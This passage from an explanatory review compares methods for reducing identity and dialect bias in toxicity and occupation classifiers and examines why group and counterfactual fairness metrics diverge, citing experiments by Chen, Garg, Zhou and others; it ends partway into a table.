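Only the last two make group and label independent, and Han and colleagues warn that the last one is very sensitive to the size of the smallest combination of group and label. They propose balancing the groups only within the label that is the good outcome, because equal opportunity concerns only that label. If the good outcome is a harmless label, their formula gives harmless comments the weights 1.06 and 0.94, as in the table, and does not reweight toxic comments.

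A developer can also add examples. By the figures given earlier, Dixon and colleagues' training data contained roughly 370 toxic and 270 harmless comments with the word "gay". Lowering the toxic share of these comments to the overall 9.6% would take about 3,200 more harmless ones. Some developers take such examples from Wikipedia articles, which they assume to be free of hate. But the articles are written differently from online comments, so the classifier could learn that the word is harmless only in encyclopaedic writing.

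All these methods need a group label for each training text, but the finished classifier can run without these labels. Part of Civil Comments includes them, while for the Founta tweets a dialect detector has to supply them.

### Swapping identity terms

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds altered copies of texts to the training data. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) gives the example "the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe". CDA adds a copy with "she" in place of "he". If the task is to predict the occupation, both versions have the label "doctor", so the pronoun no longer helps the classifier predict it.

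Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) always gives a copy with swapped identity terms the same label as the original, which can be wrong when the swap changes the meaning. For example, CDA turns "That's so gay", labelled toxic, into "That's so straight" and labels the copy toxic too. The swap can also produce nonsense, as when "I drove straight home" becomes "I drove gay home".

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) swaps words using a list of pairs, so its output depends heavily on that list. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025), a software package of debiasing methods, includes a short demonstration list that pairs "his" with "hers" and "priest" with "nun". Applied to "The priest lost his keys", this list gives "The nun lost hers keys". *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues,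 2022) builds a longer list using word embeddings, which are numerical representations that place words with similar uses close together. *FairLangProc* offers both two-sided CDA, which keeps the original text alongside the swapped version, and one-sided CDA, which replaces the original.

In the worked example, two-sided CDA also gives both groups a toxic rate of 15%, because each receives altered copies of the other's comments. But unlike reweighting, it leaves indirect cues to the group correlated with toxicity. Suppose the word "parade" occurs in half of the comments about A, equally often in toxic and harmless ones, and never in comments about B. The word is then related to toxicity only through the group. In the original data, 20% of comments with the word are toxic, compared with 13% of those without it, so a classifier can use "parade" as a stand-in for the group. Reweighting brings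 both figures to 15%, but CDA leaves them at 20% and 13% because each copy keeps the word and the label and changes only the identity term.

Garg and colleagues describe two other methods that rely on a word list. One, blindness, replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, which shows that a comment names a group but not which one. Swapping one term for another therefore cannot change the score. However, blindness also makes "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" identical, and it cannot make "Christians go to church" equivalent to "Jews go to temple", because the last word still indicates the group.

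Counterfactual logit pairing leaves the texts alone and adds a penalty during training:

total error = classification error + λ × Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here x is a comment, x′ is a randomly chosen swapped version, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and g gives the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of toxicity. The earlier scores of 0.98 and 0.02 for the "gay" and "straight" sentences correspond to logits of 3.9 and −3.9, so that pair adds 7.8λ to the total error. CDA trains the classifier to match a label on both versions, whereas logit pairing trains it to give both the same score, whatever that score is. Garg and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only to comments labelled harmless, to avoid enforcing equality where a swap changes the meaning.

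### Filtering and relabelling

Filtering methods look for examples that a classifier can get right too easily, on the theory that it does so by a shortcut. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) is one of them. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), which applies it to questions about the order of events in a text, sets out a simple version:

1. Convert each training text into numbers with a pretrained model whose weights stay fixed.
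2. Train a simple linear classifier on a random part of the texts and predict the labels of the rest.
3. Repeat this 20 times with new random parts.
4. For each text, divide the number of correct predictions by the number of predictions, and discard the text if the result is above 0.8.

The label of a toxic comment containing the word "gay" might be predicted correctly 11 times out of 12 (0.92), so AFLite removes the comment. The label of a harmless comment containing the same word might be predicted correctly only 3 times out of 12 (0.25), so AFLite keeps it. The remaining data therefore contain a higher proportion of counterexamples, which were scarce in the original data. The developer needs no group labels or word list, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that AFLite can remove examples with biases that nobody had identified.

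But a comment can also be easy to classify for a good reason. "You are an idiot" is toxic because of the word "idiot", and a linear classifier will recognise it nearly every time. AFLite cannot distinguish this useful cue from an unfair one, so it discards both kinds of example.

DataMaps, introduced in *Dataset Cartography* (2020), instead tracks a model's predictions during training. After each pass through the data, it records the probability that the model assigns to each example's given label. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines confidence as the mean of these probabilities and variability as how much they vary. Invented values for five passes illustrate the three regions of a map.

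| Region | Probability of the given label after each pass | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | High | Low |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.40, 0.90, 0.30 | Middling | High |
| Hard | 0.10, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.04 | Low | Low |

The developer then trains a new classifier on the ambiguous or hard examples alone. Hard examples are often mislabelled, so a hard subset may contain a higher share of errors than the full data. Systematic label bias, by contrast, makes the mislabelled examples easy. If annotators nearly always mark a certain AAE phrase as abusive, the wrong labels are consistent and therefore easy to learn, and the few correct labels look hard.

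In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) applied both filters to the Founta tweets, keeping a third of the training data each time. They also tried correcting the labels. They had the language model GPT-3 translate AAE tweets labeled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic.

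For example, if annotators had marked "I saw his ass yesterday" as toxic, a translation such as "I saw him yesterday" would lead to a non-toxic label. The method needs a dialect detector, a translator and a classifier that works reasonably well on white-aligned English. It also assumes that the translation preserves any real insult. If the translator softens an abusive tweet, the method would replace a correct label with a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues present the method only as a proof of concept.

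An older relabelling method, massaging, uses no information about the language. It changes just enough labels to equalise the groups' rates of toxic labels, starting with the examples closest to the decision boundary. In the worked example, it would relabel 50 toxic comments about A as harmless and 50 harmless comments about B as toxic, which brings both groups to 15% toxic. That improves the labels only if the annotators were too harsh on A and too lenient on B by these amounts. Otherwise it adds label bias to the data.

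### Adversaries, ensembles and attention

Adversarial removal acts on the classifier's internal representation, the list of numbers into which a network such as BERT converts a text before computing the score. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the group from these numbers. Meanwhile, training adjusts the main network to reduce

classification error − λ × adversary's error

The total loss falls when the main network classifies better and when the adversary predicts the group less accurately. If the adversary does no better than chance, the representation should no longer depend on the group.

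This method can in principle remove cues that no word list contains, because the representation draws on the whole text. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used it to make a classifier rely less on signs of African American English. The method needs a group label for each training text, or a dialect detector's estimate of it, but no group labels at prediction time.

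Demographic information can remain in a text's representation even when the adversary can no longer detect it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained fresh classifiers on the representations after the adversary's accuracy had fallen to chance, and these classifiers still predicted the writers' demographic attributes substantially better than chance. Later versions of the method use several adversaries and constrain them to rely on different signs of the group.

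Completely removing group information from the representation would also make the scores independent of the group, so the classifier would flag equal shares of the comments about A and B. This is demographic parity, which an informative classifier cannot combine with equal error rates when the base rates of toxicity differ, as they do here (20% and 10%). One way to avoid this conflict is to give the adversary the true label as well. The aim is then to make the representation independent of the group among toxic comments and among harmless ones separately, which corresponds to equalized odds.

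Sometimes a cue is too useful to remove. Swear words can mislead a toxicity classifier, but they are also good evidence of toxicity. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, designed their method for cues of this kind. They first train a bias-only model, which sees nothing but the suspect cue. They then train the main model together with it, combining the two models' probabilities for each label by multiplication:

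combined probability ∝ main model's probability × bias-only model's probability

Suppose the bias-only model gives any comment with the word "gay" a 0.9 probability of being toxic, and the main model starts at 0.5. If the comment is toxic, the combined probability of the correct label is 0.9, so the main model has little to learn from it. If the comment is harmless, the combined probability of the correct label is only 0.1. The main model would have to reach 0.9 for "harmless" to bring the combined probability up to 0.5, so training pushes it to use other evidence in the text. After training, the developer discards the bias-only model and uses the main model alone.

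Multiplying the main model's probabilities by the bias-only model's assumes that the cue and the rest of the text are independent once we know the label. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails, using sentence pairs with three possible labels. They added a marker that usually matched the label, and a second marker that showed when the first was random. On the random cases, an unbiased model should give the marked label an average probability of 33%. The main model gave it 22.5%, because it had learned to cancel out the bias-only model.

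Their Learned-Mixin method fixes this by learning how much the bias-only prediction should count for each text. It multiplies the logarithm of the bias-only probability by a learned number that cannot be negative. When this number is 1, the method is the same as simple multiplication, and when it is 0, the method ignores the bias-only model. With Learned-Mixin, the marked label received 34.5% in the same test. However, the number can also fall to 0 where it should not, and the main model then learns the bias. Clark and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this, but they had to set its strength using the test data.

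For toxic language, Zhou and colleagues built one bias-only model from counts of listed words and another from a dialect detector's probabilities. They could not build a usable one from identity terms. Terms such as "gay" and "Muslim" occurred in only 4.43% of the training tweets, and a model based on these terms alone was only 63% accurate. Learned-Mixin therefore needs a cue that is known in advance and common enough to predict labels by itself.

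Other versions don't require developers to know the cue in advance. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) explain in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* that developers can make the auxiliary model rely on shortcuts by keeping it small, training it briefly or showing it little data. A related method, BLIND, trains an auxiliary network to predict whether the main model will classify a text correctly. In Pérez-Peralta and colleagues' formula, each text then gets a weight of (1 − predicted chance of success)^γ. With γ = 2, a text with a 0.9 chance gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a 0.2 chance gets 0.64. Like AFLite, these versions treat ease as a sign of bias, so they risk suppressing legitimate cues.

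Attention entropy regularisation also needs no list. BERT builds its representation of each word by taking a weighted average over the words in the text, and the weights show how much attention the word pays to each of them. Entropy measures how widely the weights spread:

H = −Σ a × log(a)

where a is each weight. Over four words, equal weights give an entropy of 1.39, the maximum, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, add a penalty for low entropy to the training error. (They first average the weights over BERT's parallel attention units and rescale them, which narrows the range; the two values here would become 1.39 and 1.28.) In their illustration, a hate speech classifier wrongly flags a friendly sentence because of the word "Girl", whose attention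 rests almost entirely on itself.

Attanasio and colleagues argue that a list of identity terms forces developers to decide in advance which groups matter, so a classifier corrected for words like "wife" may remain biased about religion. Their penalty applies to every word, and the words with the lowest attention entropy after training show where the model may have overfitted. But the link between entropy and bias is indirect. A word that draws on its whole context can still raise the score, and when attention spreads widely, every other word takes in some information from an identity term such as "gay". The method also seems poorly suited to dialect, where the cue extends over many words.

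### Projections and group-specific thresholds

Projection methods remove group information from representations by geometry. If v is a direction of length 1 along which the representations of male and female texts differ, and h is a text's representation, the corrected version is

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Suppose each text is represented by only two numbers, with h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The product h · v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so h′ = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The product of h′ and v is 0, so h′ has no component along v.

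The methods differ mainly in how they find v. According to Meade and colleagues, SentenceDebias (or SentDebias) starts with a list of word pairs such as "he" and "she". It collects sentences containing these words, creates a swapped version of each, and calculates the main directions in which their representations vary. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the group, removes the directions the classifier used, and repeats the process on what remains. It needs group labels, which can be made by using a word list to sort sentences into those with male words, female words and neither. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses a single calculation instead of repeated training to find the smallest average change to the representations that leaves linear classifiers no better than a constant guess at predicting the group.

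INLP and LEACE are designed to stop linear classifiers from predicting the group, so a more flexible network may still recover it. If a developer projects a pretrained model's representations and then continues training the whole network, it may relearn the association from the task data. The same can happen with CDA when developers retrain the language model on swapped text before the classification task, as Meade and colleagues did with Wikipedia.

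Group-specific thresholds change the decisions based on a classifier's scores without changing the classifier itself. Hardt and colleagues proposed this kind of adjustment. Perspective's first model would have been a good candidate, since it scored all sentences with the word "homosexual" too high but still separated the toxic ones from the harmless ones. A higher threshold for these sentences would have removed most of the false positives.

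If the classifier cannot tell toxic from harmless comments within a group, moving that group's threshold only exchanges false positives for false negatives. One threshold per group can equalise either the TPR or the FPR, but usually not both. The developer also needs correct labels to set the thresholds, and the system has to assign every new text to a group. A word list may be enough to find the groups mentioned in a comment, but a comment that mentions two groups has no obvious threshold. To find the writer's race, the platform would have to ask its users or guess from their dialect.

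Han and colleagues take the idea further with a gated model, which feeds the group into the network itself. One part of the network processes every text, and each group also has its own part for its texts, so the model can learn that a phrase means different things in different dialects. The model again needs the group at prediction time, although they also tried substituting a neutral value.

### Prompted language models

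A model that classifies from a written instruction needs no training data, so there is nothing to reweight. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) prompted models with a definition of hate speech, the text and a question about whether the text was hateful. They tried to reduce bias by changing the prompt, whereas for BERT they used balancing, CDA and attention entropy.

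A fairness instruction tells the model to treat social groups fairly. It needs no group labels or word list, but it does not break any specified dependence. It only adds text to the model's input, so the result depends on whether the model can detect unfair treatment in its own judgments. A model that mistakes an AAE phrase for hostility could still flag the tweet, because it would not detect that the decision was unfair.

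Few-shot prompting places several labelled examples before the text to be classified. If a developer includes one toxic and one harmless comment about each of two religions, group and label are independent within the prompt, as they are after resampling. The developer needs group labels only for these examples. But four comments can show very little of the variety in real language, and what the model learned in pretraining may outweigh them.

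### Predictions from the mechanisms

The last column of the table gives the kind of bias each method should reduce, judging only by its mechanism. These are predictions for the experiments to test.

| Method | Dependence it breaks | Information needed | Bias it should suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, resampling | Between group and label in the training data | Group of each training text | Selection bias, including its effects through indirect cues |
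| CDA | Between identity term and the rest of the text, including the label | List of word pairs | Selection bias and overamplification with identity terms as the cue |
| Counterfactual logit pairing | Between identity term and score | List of identity terms | Any bias whose cue is an identity term |
| AFLite, DataMaps | Between easily learned features and label | None | Selection bias and overamplification from unknown but simple cues |
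| Relabelling by translation | Between dialect and labelling errors | Dialect detector, translator, working classifier | Label bias against a dialect |
| Adversarial removal | Between internal representation and group | Group of each training text, or dialect detector | Bias from dialect and indirect cues |
| Learned-Mixin | Between a known cue and the main model's prediction | Word list or dialect detector | Overamplification of a common cue |
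| Attention entropy regularisation | Between single words and prediction | None | Overamplification of identity terms, including unlisted ones |
| SentDebias, INLP, LEACE | Between directions in the representation and group | Word pairs or group labels | Representation bias |
| Group-specific thresholds | Between group and one error rate | Group of every new text, plus correct labels to set the thresholds | Scores too high or low for a whole group, whatever the source |
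| Fairness instruction | None in particular | None | Representation bias that the model can recognise |
| Few-shot examples | Between group and label within the prompt | A few labelled examples for each group | Representation bias with identity terms as the cue |

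## Does a method reduce only the bias that its own metric measures?

CDA leaves indirect cues such as "parade" tied to the group, so it should improve a counterfactual metric more than a group metric. Chen and colleagues tested this prediction for gender in 2024, scoring several methods on both kinds of metric in two tasks. CDA behaved roughly as predicted in both tasks. Reweighting and resampling improved both kinds of metric in one task, but in the other they improved some group metrics and made the counterfactual ones worse.

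Few researchers had looked at this question before. Chen and colleagues list five papers that evaluated counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) only with counterfactual metrics. In those papers, researchers trained a classifier on text with swapped words and then tested it by swapping words, so it was likely to score well.

### Occupations

In the first task, BERT and ALBERT, a variant of BERT with fewer weights, predicted occupations in Bias in Bios. Chen and colleagues kept the first sentence of each biography and blanked out the occupation, which gave the classifiers more information and an accuracy of about 95%. For each occupation, the group gap is the TPR for women minus the TPR for men. The counterfactual gap is the average change in the TPR when the same biographies switch from male to female words. The table gives the root mean square of each gap over the 28 occupations, in percentage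 points, averaged over three training runs, with standard deviations between runs.

| Method | ALBERT, group | ALBERT, counterfactual | BERT, group | BERT, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.85 ± 0.76 | 2.57 ± 0.51 | 7.47 ± 0.90 | 1.46 ± 0.27 |
| Oversampling | 6.43 ± 0.17 | 1.59 ± 0.04 | 6.16 ± 0.28 | 0.81 ± 0.13 |
| Undersampling | 5.60 ± 0.42 | 0.53 ± 0.40 | 5.26 ± 0.87 | 0.60 ± 0.08 |
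| Reweighting | 4.27 ± 0.43 | 0.39 ± 0.09 | 4.63 ± 0.29 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |
| CDA | 7.27 ± 0.87 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 6.49 ± 1.16 | 0.14 ± 0.05 |

With ALBERT, CDA removed more than 90% of the counterfactual gap. The group gap fell by only 0.59 points, which is less than either standard deviation, so three runs are not enough to establish that it fell. The result for BERT is just as uncertain. Reweighting lowered ALBERT's group gap by 3.58 points, more than four times the larger standard deviation, and removed 85% of the counterfactual gap. As in the "parade" example, reweighting acts on indirect cues as well as identity terms.

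Undersampling, which discards data, lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points. The other methods changed it by no more than 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues also tried Zari, a version of ALBERT whose pretraining had included CDA. Without further debiasing, its gaps were no smaller than plain ALBERT's.

### Toxic comments

The second task used comments from Civil Comments that mention women or men, with 42,523 for training and 5,448 for testing. Here a negative gap means a lower rate for women. The figures are for BERT over five runs, in percentage points.

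| Method | Share flagged, group | Share flagged, counterfactual | TPR, group | TPR, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.79 ± 0.28 | 0.89 ± 0.10 | −2.77 ± 0.67 | 2.33 ± 1.06 |
| Oversampling | −1.21 ± 0.22 | 1.33 ± 0.31 | 2.21 ± 0.35 | 5.24 ± 0.42 |
| Undersampling | −1.54 ± 0.26 | 1.67 ± 0.29 | 1.61 ± 1.11 | 4.56 ± 0.63 |
| Reweighting | −1.44 ± 0.31 | 1.44 ± 0.24 | 2.09 ± 0.85 | 4.92 ± 0.53 |
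| CDA | −3.02 ± 0.23 | 0.25 ± 0.08 | −2.62 ± 2.07 | 0.36 ± 0.57 |

Oversampling shrank the group gap in flagging from 2.79 to 1.21 points, but the counterfactual gap grew from 0.89 to 1.33 and the counterfactual TPR gap more than doubled. Reweighting and undersampling had similar effects. These increases are larger than the standard deviations, and ALBERT's counterfactual gaps grew too.

Reweighting improved both kinds of metric on the biographies but only one kind here, and the signs of the gaps may explain why. The original classifier flagged comments about women less often than comments about men (a negative gap), but changing a comment's male words to female ones made a flag slightly more likely (a positive gap). By the formula given earlier, reweighting multiplies the weight of toxic comments about women by 1.09 and of toxic comments about men by 0.90, which raises the scores of comments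 about women. This moves the negative gap closer to zero and the positive gap further from it. In Bias in Bios, the two gaps had the same sign for most occupations, so the same change in scores could reduce both.

Even the improvement in the group metrics is doubtful. In the training data, 10.0% of the comments about women are toxic, against 12.1% of those about men, and Chen and colleagues describe the test data as similar. A perfect classifier would therefore flag comments about women about 2.1 points less often than comments about men. The original classifier's gap was 0.7 points off that figure in one direction, and the oversampled classifier's was 0.9 points off in the other. Oversampling also reversed the TPR gap more than it reduced it, from 2.77 points against women to 2.21 points in their favour. The clear gain was in the FPR gap, which fell from 1.28 to 0.20 points.

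*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) shows that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups in which the positive label is more common, which is another reason to check the data first. The study used only artificial data, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

Chen and colleagues conclude that on this task each type of method increases bias on the other type's metric. Their results support this for resampling and reweighting, but not for CDA. Under CDA, the group gap in flagging grew by 0.23 points with BERT, within one standard deviation, and by 0.41 with ALBERT, where the standard deviations were 0.42 and 0.59. The FPR gap also grew slightly, while the TPR gap shrank slightly. It is safer to say that CDA failed to improve the group metrics than that it made them worse.

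### Why the two kinds of metric diverge

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues trained a much simpler classifier on the biographies. This bag-of-words classifier ignores word order and adds up one weight for each word in the text, so they could adjust its reliance on gender words by multiplying those words' weights. Setting these weights to zero eliminated the counterfactual gap for every occupation, because the male and female versions of a biography became identical to the classifier. Most of the group gaps remained. Raising the weights increased both gaps in similar patterns, so both metrics respond to gender words, but the group metric also responds to the other words that differ between men's and women's biographies.

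Suppose a classifier's score for "surgeon" is 0.3 lower when a biography uses "she" instead of "he". Suppose also that the word "pediatric" lowers the score by 0.5, and that it appears in 40% of female surgeons' biographies but 10% of male surgeons'.

- Effect of the pronoun = −0.3
- Effect of "pediatric" = −0.5 × (0.4 − 0.1) = −0.15
- Average difference between women and men = −0.45

Swapping pronouns reveals only the pronoun's effect of −0.3. If CDA removes that effect completely, the counterfactual gap is zero, but women still score 0.15 lower on average. If "pediatric" instead raised the score by 1.5, its effect would be +0.45, and women would score 0.15 higher on average even though the pronoun still lowered their scores.

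The bag-of-words classifier showed contradictions of this kind for seven occupations. The table gives the gaps in percentage points; a positive figure favours women.

| Occupation | Group TPR gap | Counterfactual TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| DJ | −11.5 | 0.8 |
| Physician | 10.5 | −0.5 |
| Pastor | 1.3 | −8.8 |
| Psychologist | 3.6 | −0.3 |
| Poet | 2.8 | −1.0 |
| Architect | 0.2 | −3.0 |
| Filmmaker | 2.0 | −0.9 |

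The classifier recognised female pastors slightly more often than male ones, but female words in a pastor's biography made recognition much less likely. Someone who saw only the group gap would conclude that the classifier treats female pastors well. Still, in all seven occupations one of the two gaps is no larger than 1.3 points, so usually one metric shows a bias and the other shows almost none. A different sample of biographies might change the signs of some gaps.

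The word list determines which words count as "other". For the biographies, Chen and colleagues swapped pronouns and the titles "Mr", "Ms" and "Mrs". They did not swap first names, or "mother" and "husband", two of the words that De-Arteaga and colleagues had found most useful for guessing a subject's gender. A longer list might let CDA reduce the group gap further. It would also make the counterfactual test stricter, since a classifier that relied on the name "Alice" could pass the current test.

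No list would close the gap completely if men and women in the same occupation write about different work. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) divides each text into a part that the protected attribute affects and a part that it does not. A counterfactually fair classifier relies only on the second part. Such a classifier also satisfies demographic parity if the second part is statistically independent of the attribute, and equalized odds if the two are independent among texts with the same label. When a metric treats pronouns as the first part and everything else as the second, neither condition holds for biographies. Demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness either. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) argues that for any classifier with demographic parity, it is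 possible to construct a causal account that fits the data and under which the classifier is counterfactually unfair.

The same divergence appears in images. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used an image editor to change the apparent sex of people in photographs. They then penalised a classifier when the edit changed its prediction of whether the person was blond, which is counterfactual logit pairing applied to images. The share of edited pairs with different predictions fell from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the equalized odds gap rose from 47.1 to 51.0 points. They attribute this to a third feature, such as hair length, that correlates with sex but is not an effect of the facial features that the editor changes. They prove that the group gap of a counterfactually fair classifier is at most the average of the largest changes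 in prediction that this third feature can cause. A counterfactually fair classifier that ignores hair length would therefore satisfy both criteria, and they report that training a classifier to rely less on such features does bring the two criteria together.

### An earlier trade-off with many identity terms

Chen and colleagues found one earlier study of text classifiers that had used both kinds of metric, by Garg and colleagues, who trained toxicity classifiers on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested them on comments from another forum. Their word list was much broader, with 35 identity terms for training, including "gay", "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim". The table gives averages over ten runs. The counterfactual gap was measured on harmless comments only, and λ is the strength of the penalty in logit pairing.

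| Method | Counterfactual gap | FPR gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| CDA | 0.127 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Here the counterfactual methods did improve a group metric. Blindness and strong logit pairing halved the FPR gap but widened the TPR gap. The FPR gap probably shrank because identity terms such as "gay" had themselves caused many of the false positives, whereas pronouns account for only a small part of the gaps in the biographies. A light penalty improved all three figures, though it barely reduced the TPR gap.

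Garg and colleagues traced part of the loss to asymmetric counterfactuals such as "That's so gay". The model with λ = 5 missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of them were toxic partly because of the group they named. It caught 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, but none of these were toxic for that reason. A classifier that has learned to ignore identity terms will miss abuse that depends on them. Restricting the penalty to harmless comments did not help, because the model still learned nearly identical representations for all the terms and applied them to toxic comments.

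CDA did poorly even by the counterfactual metric. It lowered the gap on real comments only from 0.140 to 0.127, and on harmless template sentences the gap rose from 0.180 to 0.226. None of the methods generalised well either. On 12 identity terms that the researchers kept out of training, the best method lowered the gap from 0.091 to 0.076. A method may therefore reduce its own metric only for the terms on its word list.

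A classifier can have a counterfactual gap of zero and still flag harmless sentences. With blindness, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.61, so the classifier flagged both at a threshold of 0.5. With logit pairing at λ = 5, both scored 0.14.

### Combining the methods

If CDA makes a classifier rely less on gender words and balancing makes it rely less on other cues, a classifier trained with both should do well on both metrics. Chen and colleagues tried three combinations. For the biographies, they either resampled the data and then added gender-swapped copies, or added the copies and gave each one the same weight as its original. The table shows BERT's results with the combinations beside its results with each method alone.

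| Method | Biographies, group | Biographies, counterfactual | Share flagged, group | Share flagged, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.47 | 1.46 | −2.79 | 0.89 |
| Reweighting | 4.63 | 0.38 | −1.44 | 1.44 |
| CDA | 6.49 | 0.14 | −3.02 | 0.25 |
| Oversampling and CDA | 5.49 | 0.12 | −2.09 | 0.18 |
| Undersampling and CDA | 4.67 | 0.13 | −1.90 | 0.11 |
| Reweighting and CDA | 4.60 | 0.15 | −1.76 | 0.33 |

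On the biographies, adding CDA to reweighting left the group gap unchanged but cut the counterfactual gap from 0.38 to 0.15 points. Reweighting had already achieved most of the improvement there, so the combination matters more for the toxic comments, where no single method had improved both metrics but all three combinations did. Oversampling with CDA also came closest to the gap of about −2.1 that a perfect classifier would have, and none of the combinations lowered the overall AUC.

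The recipes did not transfer from one dataset to the other. Many comments mention both women and men, so a gender swap can change which gender dominates, and the swapped copy may need a different weight from its original. When Chen and colleagues gave each copy the same weight as its original, BERT's gaps were −2.30 and 0.16. Weighting each copy by its new gender gave −1.82 and 0.65, and giving every copy a weight of 1 gave −1.76 and 0.33. They chose the last option as the best balance and used the same figures in their main comparison, which may make the method look slightly better than it is. A developer with new data would have to repeat this search and measure both gaps each time.

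The study covers two genders, English text and methods that change the training data. Wang and colleagues later compared methods on group and counterfactual metrics for race and religion as well.

### Later results

Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict the finding that CDA does little to improve group metrics. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), a classifier was right on 98.6% of the male examples and 91.3% of the female ones. Adding pronoun-swapped copies reduced the gap from 7.2 points to 0.7. This can happen when pronouns account for most of the group gap, so the result fits the bag-of-words explanation even though it differs from the result on biographies.

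The other study, *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025), trained a Dutch version of BERT on swapped posts. With its best swapping method, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.38 to 0.06 and the equalized odds gap from 0.53 to 0.11. But the study measured fairness on 34 short templates, such as "hug" followed by an identity term, filled with 85 different terms. Every group therefore had the same sentences apart from its own name. A group metric on such data cannot pick up indirect cues, so it measures nearly the same thing as a counterfactual metric, and the improvement is weak evidence that the model is fairer on real posts.

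The Dutch study also found that CDA does not always improve its own metric. The counterfactual gap fell from 0.36 to 0.001 on harmless templates but rose from 0.11 to 0.20 on toxic ones. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps added noise to the training data. For example, one of their methods changed a phrase about coming out as female into one about coming out as young.

With prompted language models, a group metric can also improve while a counterfactual metric stays the same. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) asked five models to sort descriptions of emergency patients into five levels of urgency, using 9,346 pairs that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Telling Gemini-3-Flash to ignore demographics cut the group metric, the gap between women and men in the share rated in the top two levels, from 2.1 to 0.6 percentage points. The counterfactual metric,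 the share of pairs whose two descriptions were rated differently, stayed at 11.7%.

The unchanged 11.7% may have little to do with gender, however. When Young and Matthews replaced a patient's name with another of the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", Gemini's rating changed in 18.5% of cases, although that test ran on a different hosting service. Some models' ratings changed even without a change in wording. After the researchers removed name, age and gender from the descriptions, which should have made the two in each pair identical, DeepSeek-V3.1 still rated 11.9% of pairs differently, compared with 12.0% before. Most of its original changes could therefore have been random.

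Any test that swaps gender words can count a model's general sensitivity to wording as bias. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports that swapping gender in 919 medical exam questions changed a language model's answers at nearly the same rate as harmless rephrasing, around 15%. It recommends measuring that baseline first, then testing statistically whether the swap changes more answers. Chen and colleagues' counterfactual gap has the opposite weakness, because it can miss real bias. It averages signed differences, so random changes in opposite directions cancel, but so do real ones, for example if female words count against some surgeons and in favour of others. A gap near zero therefore shows only that neither gender has an advantage on average.

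Such cancelling can hide effects that matter to individuals. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studied language models that summarise and score job applications. Changing the applicant's name shifted some scores even where the differences between groups had vanished. An audit based on group averages would have missed the largest shifts, which affected a minority of applicants.

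## Do identity words, dialect and indirect cues need different methods?

Experiments suggest that dialect and indirect cues need different methods from identity words. A developer who knows which words trigger a bias can swap them, blank them out or add counterexamples. This works for pronouns and identity terms. But a tweet in African American English (AAE), or a post that reveals its author's age or gender only through style and subject matter, may contain none of these words. Methods that cut false positives from particular words barely narrowed the gap between Black and white authors, while correcting the training labels narrowed it most.

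Zhou and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2021, using AFLite, DataMaps and Learned-Mixin. They trained RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, on about 86,000 non-spam tweets from the Founta dataset. They counted the 32,000 abusive or hateful tweets as toxic and the other 54,000 as harmless. They used the same model and dataset for every cue, so differences in model or data can't explain why a method worked for one cue and failed for another.

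### Swear words and identity terms

Zhou and colleagues listed three kinds of words: swear words that name no group, neutral identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim", and identity terms that can be offensive, including reclaimed slurs. They measured the FPR on test tweets containing each kind. The table shows average percentages over three training runs, with standard deviations. The filters kept a third of the training tweets, so their baseline is a random third.

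| Method | Accuracy | FPR, neutral identity terms | FPR, swear words |
|---|---|---|---|
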